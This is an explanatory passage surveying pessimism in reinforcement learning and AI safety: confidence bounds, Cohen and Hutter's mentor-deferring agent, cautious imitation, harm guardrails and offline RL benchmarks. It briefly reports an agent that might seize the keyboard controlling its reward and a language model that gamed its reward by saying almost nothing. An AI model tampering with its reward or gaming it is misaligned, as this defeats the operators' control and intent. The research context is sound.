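In their first experiment, Ryu and colleagues simulated a problem with extremely uneven weights. Context i occurs with probability proportional to 1/i², and in that context the old policy takes one of the two actions with probability only 1/i³. For example, context 10 comes up in about 0.6% of rounds, and a new policy that always takes that action gets a weight of 1,000 there. They compared lower bounds over 100 runs of 10,000 rounds each.

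The empirical Bernstein bound, which relies on the variance measured in the data, fluctuated whenever a very large weight appeared, while PUB's bound stayed stable. The betting bound from *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* was about as high on average as PUB's with two of its three parameter settings, but varied more from run to run. The difference between its 10th and 90th percentiles was about 0.07, compared with about 0.04 for PUB.

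The second experiment tested policy selection. Ryu and colleagues turned three classification data sets of a million examples each into bandit problems, in which a policy picks a class and only the reward for that class is observed. The old policy followed a well-trained classifier 90% of the time and picked at random otherwise. Seven training methods with eight parameter settings each produced 56 candidate policies, and the experiment compared four rules for selecting among them in 50 runs. The table shows the selected policies' percentage improvement over one trained without pessimism, averaged over the three data sets.

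| Selection rule | Trained on 1% of the data | On 10% | On all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUB | 35.2 | 29.3 | 11.3 |
| Earlier betting bound | 32.6 | 28.5 | 6.5 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 28.2 | 33.7 | 12.5 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 26.3 | 31.1 | 11.9 |

Logarithmic smoothing, which Otmane Sakhi and others published in 2024, replaces each weighted reward with a logarithm. Ryu and colleagues conclude that PUB outperforms the existing methods. In their statistical tests, PUB was the best rule or indistinguishable from the best in all nine combinations of data set and training size. But it had the highest average in only two of the nine and tied for the highest in one other. On one data set, its average improvement was 20.8%, compared with 29.8% for empirical Bernstein, yet the test did not distinguish the two. The results therefore support PUB as a safe choice that needs no tuning, with its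 largest advantage when training data are scarce, but they don't show that it usually selects better policies.

### Freezing

PUB can compare 56 policies one by one, but training a neural network requires a search through infinitely many. Ryu and colleagues found PUB's bound too awkward to maximize directly, so for training they score every weighted reward x and look for the policy with the highest total score.

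Logarithmic smoothing uses the score ln(1 + kx), where k is a parameter. Freezing uses the same score when kx is at most 1, and a score of 0 otherwise. With k = 0.1, a weighted reward of 5 scores 0.41 under both rules, while a weighted reward of 1,000 scores 4.6 under logarithmic smoothing and 0 under freezing. A third rule, clipping, caps the score at ln 2, or about 0.69. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (2024) instead uses implicit exploration, which adds a constant to the old policy's probability when computing the weight, so that no weight can become extremely large.

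Freezing is pessimistic because it ignores the rewards most likely to reflect luck. This makes the total score less variable, but it can give a good policy a low score. In the shop that showed B to one visitor in 1,000, freezing with k = 0.1 would give the policy of always showing B a score of 0, even if every visitor who saw B bought something. A smaller k would avoid this, but rare sales would then count again.

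Ryu and colleagues prove a regret bound for all three scores. The bound depends on the best policy's weighted rewards and has the same order as the earlier bound for logarithmic smoothing. In their experiments, they used PUB to choose k. Adding freezing to logarithmic smoothing improved the trained policies when data were scarce and made little difference otherwise.

Li, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Bounds for [0,1]-Valued Regression via Betting Loss*, also use betting to train programs that predict a value between 0 and 1.

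### Comparison with the pessimistic bettor

The pessimistic bettor pulls estimates down, whereas a lower confidence bound starts at 0, because no bettor has won anything yet, and rises only when a bettor's winnings rule out a low value. Using the bound is pessimistic because it means rating an arm no higher than those winnings justify.

The two methods also limit wealth in different ways. In Appel and Kosoy's market, the pessimist can gain only what other bettors lose. In a test of m, a share always costs m and nobody has to cover the bettor's gains. The bettor's wealth can grow without limit if the arm's true mean is above m. If the true mean is m, the only limit is that the wealth is unlikely to grow large.

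For a single arm whose mean never changes, a lower confidence bound therefore gives a stronger guarantee. With high probability it never exceeds the mean, while the optimism bound limits only the total excess over all rounds. But the mean does change in the earlier example, where the arm gives a reward of 1 for 500 rounds and 0.7 for the next 500. With b = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the lower confidence bound is 0.99 after the first stretch and still 0.84 at the end of the second, so it exceeds the arm's current mean throughout the second stretch. If both stretches were twice as long, the total excess would roughly double, while the optimism bound would grow by a factor of only 1.4.

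## An agent that trusts the worst of its probable models

A lower confidence bound keeps an agent from overrating an arm that it has pulled many times. It helps less with an action that the agent can take only once and cannot undo, because the agent then has to rely on its models of what will follow. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed for such situations. The agent judges each policy by the worst case over its most probable models and can hand a decision to a mentor, either a human or a program known to be safe.

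### Choosing by the worst of the top models

The agent starts with a list of models, which may be infinite as long as its members can be numbered. Each model gives exact probabilities for the next observation and reward, and these may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent gives every model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. The value of a policy under a model is a weighted average of the rewards the model predicts, with less weight on later rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1.

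At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the models by their current probability.
2. It takes models from the top of the ranking until they hold more than a fraction β of the total probability.
3. For every policy, it finds the lowest value under any of these top models.
4. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.

This is β-pessimism. Suppose the agent has three models and two possible actions:

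| Model | Probability | Value of action X | Value of action Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.5, the agent needs only the first model, and it picks X because X's 0.9 is more than Y's 0.5. With β = 0.8, it needs the first two models. X is then worth 0.8 in the worst case, so the agent still picks it. With β = 0.95, it needs all three. X is then worth only 0.1 in the worst case, so the agent picks Y.

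The agent switches at β = 0.9. Once a model is among the top models, its probability no longer matters, so the third model rules out X at 10% just as it would at 60%. An agent that averaged over the models would value X at 0.79 and choose it.

### Traps and the mentor

With β = 0.95, the agent never stops taking Y, even if X is worth 0.9. All three models make the same predictions about Y, so the results of taking it never change the models' probabilities.

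Exploring at random would end the lock-in, but it is dangerous in a world with traps, situations an agent can enter but never leave. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that are guaranteed to become optimal eventually in any computable environment, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Such an agent has to keep exploring, and they proved that it ends up destroyed or incapacitated, under an assumption about the true environment. Traps also rule out a general regret bound, since no agent can know in advance which untried action is the trap.

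Cohen and Hutter therefore leave exploration to the mentor and use the mentor's performance as their standard. The agent keeps a second set of beliefs, about what the mentor would do, and updates them whenever the mentor acts. To decide whether to defer, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It computes the value of the mentor's policy in that world and defers if

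value of the mentor's policy > worst-case value of the agent's own policy + Z,

where Z is a fresh random number above 0, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2. Because Z can be very small, any advantage of the mentor gives some chance of deferring, and a larger advantage gives a larger chance. The agent also defers whenever its own worst-case value is 0.

Suppose the agent in the example has β = 0.95 and is sure that the mentor would take X. Its own worst-case value is 0.5. If it draws the first model, the mentor's advantage is 0.4 and the chance of deferring is 20%. With the second model the chance is 15%, and with the third it is zero. Overall, the agent has a 16.5% chance of deferring.

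Now suppose X gives a reward of either 1 or almost nothing, and the mentor takes X and gets 1. The third model's probability falls from 10% to about 1.3%, so the first two models together now have more than 95% of the probability. The worst-case value of X rises to 0.8, the agent starts taking X itself, and its chance of deferring drops to about 3.4%.

### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the agent's models, that the mentor's true policy is among its models of the mentor, and that every actual reward is above some small positive number. They then prove two results about performance, both of which hold with probability 1:

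- In the long run, the value of the agent's policy is at least that of the mentor's.
- The probability of deferring approaches zero.

The argument for the first result is roughly this. If the mentor's policy stayed clearly more valuable than the agent's, the agent would keep deferring to the mentor from time to time and seeing what the mentor's actions lead to. Its top models would learn to predict those results, so the worst-case value of the mentor's policy would approach its true value. Since the agent always picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, it could not go on choosing one that was clearly worse.

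Neither result gives a rate of convergence. The agent may take arbitrarily long to match the mentor, and it may keep deferring forever, though less and less often.

The agent can also surpass the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, so the mentor averages 0.75. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever β is. Its average reward is therefore higher than the mentor's, but this also means that raising β does not turn the agent into a copy of the mentor.

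### Why the agent respects precedent

The main safety result is that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause a given unprecedented event unless the mentor causes it first. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

For each event, the proof uses a model that I will call the doom model. This model is identical to the true world until the event happens, then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Cohen and Hutter's list contains every model that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory. If a program can recognize the event within similar limits, the doom model is on the list.

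Suppose the true model starts with a probability of one in a thousand and the doom model with one in a million, and let β be 0.99999999. The proof has three steps.

1. Until the event happens, the two models make the same predictions, so the true model stays exactly a thousand times as probable as the doom model.
2. The models outside the top set together hold less than 1 − β, or one in a hundred million. The doom model can therefore leave the top set only if its probability falls a hundredfold, and the true model's probability would have to fall a hundredfold with it. The chance that this ever happens is at most 1/100, by the same kind of inequality that keeps a bettor who makes only fair bets from getting rich.
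3. As long as the doom model is in the top set, any policy that would cause the event now has a worst-case value of 0. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent defers to the mentor.

In general, the chance that the agent causes the event first is at most

(1 − β) / (prior probability of the doom model).

More complicated events have less probable doom models, so they require a higher β. Letting the mentor act alone for a while can help, because it raises the probability of the true model. If that probability rises from one in a thousand to nearly 1, the doom model's probability rises to nearly one in a thousand, and β = 0.99999 is then enough. More observations can't raise the doom model's probability much further, because the two models make the same predictions until the event happens.

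The theorem covers only events that an action causes at once. In an online post, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) points out that "taking an action that will eventually cause the event" is also an event that happens at once. But a program may need more time or memory to recognize it, and then the guarantee may not apply. The theorem also applies equally to harmful and useful events, so a β that prevents an unprecedented disaster also keeps the agent from being the first to cause useful events that are equally simple.

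Cohen also argues informally that a much lower β would prevent one particular failure. An advanced agent might have two models of its reward. In one, the reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and in the other, on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that believed the second might seize the keyboard. If both models are in the top set, seizing it has a low value under the first, because it would not satisfy the operators, so the agent prefers to do what they want.

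### What the guarantees cost

All these guarantees hold only if the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter consider this requirement harmless in theory, because their list can include every computable world, but no real agent could work through such a list. They did not present a practical algorithm for a powerful agent. Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that searches for a simple model consistent with past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad under that model. He warns that such approximations might invalidate the safety results.

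*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use Bayesian models. It assumes that an action the mentor took in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. Even with this assumption, it proves that in general an agent must either keep asking for help or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the usual sense, the agent's rate of asking and its extra risk over the mentor's both approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this method, in which the agent acts alone in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

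The mentor need not be able to say what is safe. Cohen replied to one critic that the mentor only has to act safely.

A more serious doubt is whether an agent with a safe β would be useful. Cohen expects that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it acted and would be less likely to outperform humans. He says he doesn't know how useful it would be at a level of pessimism people could trust. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, took this to mean that the agent might always defer. For any fixed β below 1, the theorem rules that out in the long run, but it gives no rate, so the agent could still defer for an impractically long time.

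Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would still often beat a human mentor, because people miss many patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. The argument is weaker for the β of 0.99999999 in the example, where a model with a probability of one in a hundred million could block a plan. In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen describes the extreme case, where the agent can't act because every action has some plausible story that ends badly. More training data can rule out such stories by showing that some actions turned out fine.

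### Cautious imitation

The same idea works for an agent that only imitates. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the agent has many models of a demonstrator. Its probability of taking an action is the lowest that any of its most probable models assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator. If one of two such models gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other gives them 0.5 each, the agent takes the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks 20% of the time.

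The top set here follows a slightly different rule, which includes a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every model ranked above it. In the example with actions X and Y, the third model is included if α is 0.1 or less, so a small α has the same effect as a high β. The true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior probability.

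Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million models of her. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 involved a request, it asked for her help an average of about 487 times, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. The theoretical limit on asking is far looser. For this example, it caps the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities at about 10⁵⁰ if all the models start equally probable.

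*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) applies this imitator to language models. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while limiting how far it may drift from a base model that imitates human text. But in a new situation, a Bayesian imitator can't rule out every action a human would never take, so a reward-seeking agent can take some of those actions while staying close to the imitator.

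In their experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The model stayed within its permitted drift from the base model but learned to say almost nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the base model's conversations 89% of the time.

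In theory, a pessimistic imitator would close this gap. As long as the true model of the human is in the top set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human would, so an agent that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the human. The agent may sometimes have no permitted action and need to ask for help. Nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

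### Cautious bounds on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the worst of the probable models to check another agent's actions. Its guardrail finds the highest probability of harm that any top model gives an action, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit. Suppose the three models in the earlier example put the chance of harm at 1%, 2% and 30%, and the limit is 5%. The average, weighted by the models' probabilities, is 4.2%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. The paper's guardrail would block it if the third model were in the top set.

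If α is less than δ times the true model's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm for every action at every step, even if the data change over time.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit problem with ten arms, in which a reward above a certain threshold made the bandit explode and ended the episode. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the opposite. The test gives little reason to prefer the worst case to the average. There was no mentor, and an episode ended if the guardrail rejected every arm. They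 list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest a mentor as a possible remedy.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a guardrail that withholds an answer when the predicted harm is too high. Theirs relies on a single predictor trained to approximate the Bayesian average over hypotheses. Their safety argument is relative to that average, so it does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal.

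### Cohen and Kosoy on their two methods

Cohen's agent and Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agent both maximize a worst case, and the two researchers discussed the resemblance online. Kosoy thought the methods were very different. Cohen uses pessimism to avoid traps, but assumes that the truth is among the agent's models. Infra-Bayesianism handles the case where no model describes the world exactly, and has little to do with traps. Cohen agreed that his proofs depend on that assumption, but noted that his rule for picking actions resembles hers. He concluded that they were proving different things about similar objects. Kosoy replied that there might be a way to merge the two approaches.

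In the three-model example, each model is single-valued, so an infra-Bayesian agent has no worst case to take within a model. It averages across the models, values X at 0.79 and chooses it, even if the third model's low value for X comes from a trap.

Appel and Kosoy's regret bound doesn't protect against traps either. In their setting, a true model must allow whatever the environment might do after any history, including one in which the agent has fallen into a trap. If a trap can reduce every later reward to 0, every true model must allow a reward of 0 for every action. The maximin value is then 0, so low regret doesn't guarantee any reward. In separate work on traps, which Cohen and Hutter cite, Kosoy proved a regret bound in 2019 for an agent with an expert mentor and a finite list of models that includes the truth.

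### How β differs from the stake λ

Raising either β or the pessimistic bettor's stake λ makes an agent more pessimistic. β determines which models can rule out an action before the agent has tried it, while λ determines how quickly the bettor gains influence after rewards fall short of the estimates.

Suppose X is really worth 0.1. With β = 0.95, Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids X from the start, unless the mentor chooses it. If the bettors in Appel and Kosoy's market held wealth in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first estimate for X would be roughly 0.8, well above the 0.5 for Y. The agent would probably try X, and the estimate would fall as poor rewards came in. That works well if the agent can then switch to Y, but if X is a trap, the lower estimate comes too late.

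A good stake is also easier to choose than a safe β, since it depends only on the number of rounds and need not be precise. A safe β depends on the prior probability of a model of an event that perhaps nobody has thought of. If that prior is one in a million, the precedent theorem gives no protection for β = 0.9999, because its upper bound on the probability of causing the event is above 1.

Experience also changes the effects of the two parameters differently. At any fixed β, the top models come to agree with the truth about the results of the policy the agent follows, so the agent's worst-case value for that policy approaches the true value. But the pessimistic bettor can keep an estimate at the bottom of a true model's set indefinitely, even if the actual rewards are higher.

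## What pessimism gained and cost in experiments

### A bandit with a rare disaster

A simple way to test a worst-case agent is to give it two arms and add a rare, large loss to the one that pays more often. Manish Aryal and colleagues did this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not a safe one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The reported figures imply runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of this loss per pull, so in a risky world the 0.7 arm loses 9.3 per pull on average.

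The worst-case agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better, but not to whether the world is risky. It calculates each arm's expected reward in a safe world and in a risky one, rates the arm by the lower of the two, and takes the arm with the highest rating. The Bayesian agents also assign a probability to the world being risky. The table shows results for agents that always take the arm they rate highest. Regret is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

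| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a disaster | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior overestimated the trapped arm, valuing it at about 0.6 instead of −9.3 once it had learned which arm gave positive rewards more often. It could correct this estimate only after a disaster, when a single reward of −1,000 proved that the world was risky. The Bayesian agent with the right prior had the same results as the worst-case agent. Thompson sampling with the right prior did worse, with disasters in 7.5% of runs and a median regret of 28.8, because it sometimes tried the trapped arm.

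In the mostly safe worlds, the worst-case agent's regret was close to the maximum of 40. It took the worse arm in about 99 of the 100 rounds and collected roughly 30 units of reward instead of 70. This is the lock-in described earlier, because the agent can't learn whether the better arm has a trap by pulling the worse one.

The two priors in the test are extreme. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm gives a reward more often should avoid that arm if the chance of a risky world is above 4%, because 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. With a prior of 10%, the Bayesian agent would probably have behaved much like the worst-case agent. Based on the medians in the table, the worst-case agent does better than the Bayesian agent with the 1% prior if more than about 6% of worlds are risky.

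In another test by Aryal and colleagues, the chance of a reward may change in every round, but stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The worst-case agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4, and would not switch even if the first arm gave more reward for a long time. Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some took the first arm. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also take the second arm.

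Experiments this small can confirm that an agent behaves as the theory predicts, and they make it easy to trace a loss to its cause. They can't show how often real problems resemble the risky world, and the choice of −1,000 and 1% directly determines the size of the gain. Unlike Appel and Kosoy's betting scheme, the agent has no market or pessimistic bettor, and it never takes an action to test a model. Aryal and colleagues note that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and that their code handles only problems with few outcomes and a situation that doesn't change.

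### Conservative learning from fixed data

Most experiments with pessimism use neural networks and fixed data, where the overestimates are mainly for actions missing from the data. Many use D4RL, a collection of data sets from simulated robots, such as a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Some of the data come from random policies, half-trained policies, or a mixture. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

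Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and others introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the usual training loss. The penalty grows when the network assigns higher values to actions outside the data than to those in it, and a parameter sets the penalty's weight. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) describes the method's use on healthcare data that cover only a small fraction of the possible situations.

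EDAC, a method from 2021, trains several value networks on the same data and uses the lowest of their estimates. These estimates tend to differ widely for actions that are rare in the data, so the lowest is often far below the average.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) lists average scores for many such methods on 12 D4RL data sets. Conservative Q-learning scores 61.6, EDAC 76.0, and VIPO, a conservative method from 2025, 83.6. Much of the difference between conservative Q-learning and EDAC comes from a few data sets. On data from a half-trained hopper, for example, they score 61.9 and 101.6.

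### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Scores like these may depend less on the rewards than one would expect. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in the data before training with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. The hopper's true reward is for staying upright and moving forward, so with the signs reversed it should get the most reward by falling over at once.

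The table shows true scores on three hopper data sets. All but the first two columns are for ATAC, a pessimistic method from 2022.

| Source of the data | Average in the data | Imitation | True rewards | All 0 | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Half-trained policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Mixture of policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |

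On the data from the half-trained policy, all three wrong rewards gave better results than the true ones. The hopper trained on reversed rewards stayed upright for an average of 998 steps out of a possible 1,000, compared with 808 when trained on the true rewards. Episodes in the data lasted 457 steps on average.

This happens because the recording stops when the hopper falls. A pessimistic algorithm has no data on what would happen next, so it assumes the worst. It therefore chooses actions that keep it in familiar situations for as long as possible, which for a hopper means staying on its foot. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes whatever rewards the data contain, subject to staying within the situations and actions that the data cover. If every policy that stays within the data is a good one, the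 algorithm will perform well almost regardless of the rewards.

A small grid world, where the agent should reach a key and avoid lava, also illustrates this. The recordings stop early when the agent touches the lava, and an agent that has reached the key can stay there forever. Pessimistic value iteration reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, while an agent that imitated the data failed.

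The effect disappears when good recordings are not longer than bad ones, as with the halfcheetah, a third robot, whose recordings all last 1,000 steps. With data from a half-trained policy, conservative Q-learning scored 57.2 with the true rewards and about 43 with each of the wrong ones. With data from a random policy, it scored 30.7 with the true rewards and between −5.4 and 1.0 with the wrong ones. Varied data also weaken the effect, because they leave more ways to survive without doing well. On the mixed hopper data, conservative Q-learning scored 79.7 with the true rewards and less than 8 with any of the wrong ones.

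Two details of the experiment make the hopper results less surprising. First, in the data with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the steps where the hopper falls, so that falling would count as leaving the data. When they did the same with the true rewards, ATAC's score on the random policy's data rose from 5.6 to 18.8, so most of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards there came from this change. On the half-trained policy's data, it rose only from 84.8 to 88.1. Second, they tried four degrees of pessimism for each data set and kind of reward and kept the one with the best true score, so the true rewards still had some influence on the result.

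The same pessimism can make an agent safer. In a test on 16 simulated safety tasks, ATAC was trained on data from which every unsafe step had been deleted. It stayed within the safety limit in nine tasks, while the best specialized method for each task, trained on all the data, did so in seven. In four tasks that involve circling, however, ATAC exceeded the limit by a factor of about three to six. It also often earned less reward than the specialized methods. In one task where a robot has to push an object, its normalized reward was 0.18, compared with 0.33 for the specialized method.

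An agent that mostly tries to stay within its data is hard to steer with rewards. Li and colleagues warn that if the data contain social biases, relabelling the rewards may not remove them. They recommend testing algorithms on wrong rewards as well as true ones, because a high score on true rewards alone may reflect how the data were recorded more than skill at maximizing reward.

### Learning without conservatism

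Ni and colleagues question whether learning from fixed data needs pessimism. Their first example has two arms, and the data cover only the first. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty never tries the second. A Bayesian agent that expects to make 100 pulls tries the second arm for a while, then settles on whichever seems better. It loses a little reward if the second arm is worse, but gains on nearly every later pull if it is better.

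Their algorithm, NEUBAY, applies this idea to robots. It works roughly as follows:

1. It trains 100 models of the environment on the data. How much they disagree about an action serves as a measure of uncertainty.
2. It picks one model at random, starts from a recorded situation, and uses the model to simulate what would happen next. The simulation stops at the end of the episode, or when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data.
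3. It trains a policy on the simulated and recorded steps to earn the highest average reward, without a penalty for uncertainty. The policy remembers the whole episode, so it can adapt to what it observes.

Values can still be overestimated, because the training target adds the simulated rewards to a stored value for the situation where the simulation stops, and that stored value is usually the part that is too high. Its weight in the target shrinks with every simulated step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error in the stored value keeps 99% of its size after one step, 53% after 64 steps and 8% after 256.

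NEUBAY's simulations often ran for 64 to 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered the level of disagreement at which simulations stopped, the simulations became shorter and the estimated values rose far above the rewards the policies could earn. At the strictest setting, the average score on the 12 D4RL data sets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

The next table compares NEUBAY with the best conservative method on each of four groups of data sets. For the last two groups, the comparison includes only methods that also learn a model of the environment.

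| Tasks | Data sets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, finding a way through a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY's average is lower in every group, although it set a new record on seven of the 33 data sets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on five of the 11 low-quality data sets, five of the seven that were of medium quality and moderately varied, and three of the 15 that were of medium quality but covered only a narrow range of behaviour. Pessimism therefore had its clearest advantage where the data covered a decent policy and little else, much as the theory for fixed data would suggest.

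Adding an uncertainty penalty back to the same algorithm shows more directly how much caution can hurt performance. Across the 12 D4RL data sets, the average score was 80.4 with a penalty weight of 0.2, almost the same as with no penalty, but it fell to 73.1 at a weight of 1 and 57.4 at a weight of 5. Heavy penalties significantly lowered scores on six of eight low-quality data sets. But a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on data from a half-trained hopper, and from 24.5 to 48.2 on data from a random hopper. The best weight was different for each data set.

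Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each data set by testing the finished policies in the real environment, as researchers usually do in these comparisons. Anyone who has only fixed data, such as a hospital that wants to learn from old records, can't choose settings this way.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the case against conservatism to agents that keep learning after deployment. If training on fixed data leaves an action with almost no probability, the agent may take a very long time to rediscover it, even when a few trials would show that it works well. Further training can narrow the range of actions even more. They propose that training on fixed data should preserve some probability for untested actions and give the policy a memory, so that it can explore and correct its mistakes.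 Their argument is about goals, and they present no new experiments to support it. They add that an adaptive policy can still avoid risk.

### Adjusting pessimism during learning

If the right degree of pessimism differs from task to task, an agent that gathers its own data might find it by trial and error. Moskovitz and colleagues, whose optimistic and pessimistic agents each did better on one of two robots, built such an agent. It keeps two estimates of every value and combines them into

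average + b · spread,

where the spread is the difference between the two estimates divided by √2. The agent sets b to either 0 or −1. If the two estimates are 10 and 12, it uses 11 in the first case and about 9.6 in the second. They call the first setting optimistic, because the average of two learned estimates tends to be too high.

A small bandit algorithm chooses b, which sets the degree of pessimism, at the start of each episode. Its feedback is the episode's total reward minus the previous episode's. If performance improves, the algorithm becomes more likely to choose the same b again. Values it rarely chooses get larger adjustments. This resembles a market with several pessimistic bettors whose stakes differ, except that the degree of pessimism depends on how much the agent's performance improves, not on whether its estimates were too high.

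Moskovitz and colleagues added the method to TD3, which always uses the lower of two estimates. They also made TD3 learn the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only its average. The table shows the average reward over ten runs of a million steps.

| Robot | TD3 | With distributions | With the bandit | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,003 | 5,445 | 5,899 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 11,170 | 12,477 | 13,144 |
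| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,392 | 3,458 | 3,688 |
| Walker2d | 4,412 | 4,560 | 4,832 | 5,111 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 5,642 | 6,096 | 6,336 |

The bandit alone raised the reward by 30% for the HalfCheetah and 44% for the Ant, so constant pessimism had considerably lowered the reward on those tasks. For the Humanoid and the Hopper, it added only 1% or 2%. OAC, which explores with optimistic estimates but trains on pessimistic ones, scored 11,723 with the HalfCheetah, higher than TD3, but 2,896 with the Hopper, lower than TD3.

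The bandit chose optimism more often for the HalfCheetah and pessimism more often for the Hopper. For the Ant, it became more pessimistic for about half of the training and then more optimistic again. On the HalfCheetah and the Hopper, Moskovitz and colleagues also compared the adaptive agent with two agents that each used a single setting throughout. The adaptive agent matched the better of the two on each robot but did not clearly beat it. Its advantage was that it didn't require knowing in advance which setting was better.

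The experiments also included six tasks in which the agent sees only images. After 100,000 steps, the method had a higher average reward in all six than the algorithm it was based on. The gain ranged from 2% to 35% across tasks, though part of it again came from learning distributions. The method can choose only among degrees of pessimism listed beforehand, and it needs new episodes to compare them, so it doesn't carry over directly to fixed data. *UNIQ* (2026) is meant for fixed data and adapts its degree of pessimism using conformal calibration, a statistical technique for measuring uncertainty.

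Kobayashi (2024), in *DROP*, keeps many degrees of optimism and pessimism at once. The idea comes from studies of dopamine neurons in the brain, some of which respond more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones. Each of several value estimates learns from its own surprise δ, the difference between its new target and its old value, but first converts it to

(e^(kδ) − 1) / k,

with a different k for each estimate. With k = 1, a surprise of +1 counts as 1.72 and a surprise of −1 as −0.63, so that estimate becomes optimistic. With k = −1 the sizes are the other way round, and the estimate becomes pessimistic. The policy learns from the median of the converted surprises.

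The values of k are spread evenly on a suitable scale, regardless of how well the agent performs. Kobayashi reports that the method learned stably on all the tasks. A simpler version, which only used different learning rates for good and bad surprises, learned poorly because its pessimistic estimates did not stabilize.

### Choosing among a language model's answers

The optimizer's curse shows up clearly in language models. Developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts how people or automatic checks would rate an answer. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to the same question and the system returns the one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets a higher predicted reward than any good answer. The chance of returning a bad answer is then 1% with ten answers and more than 99.9% with 8,192.

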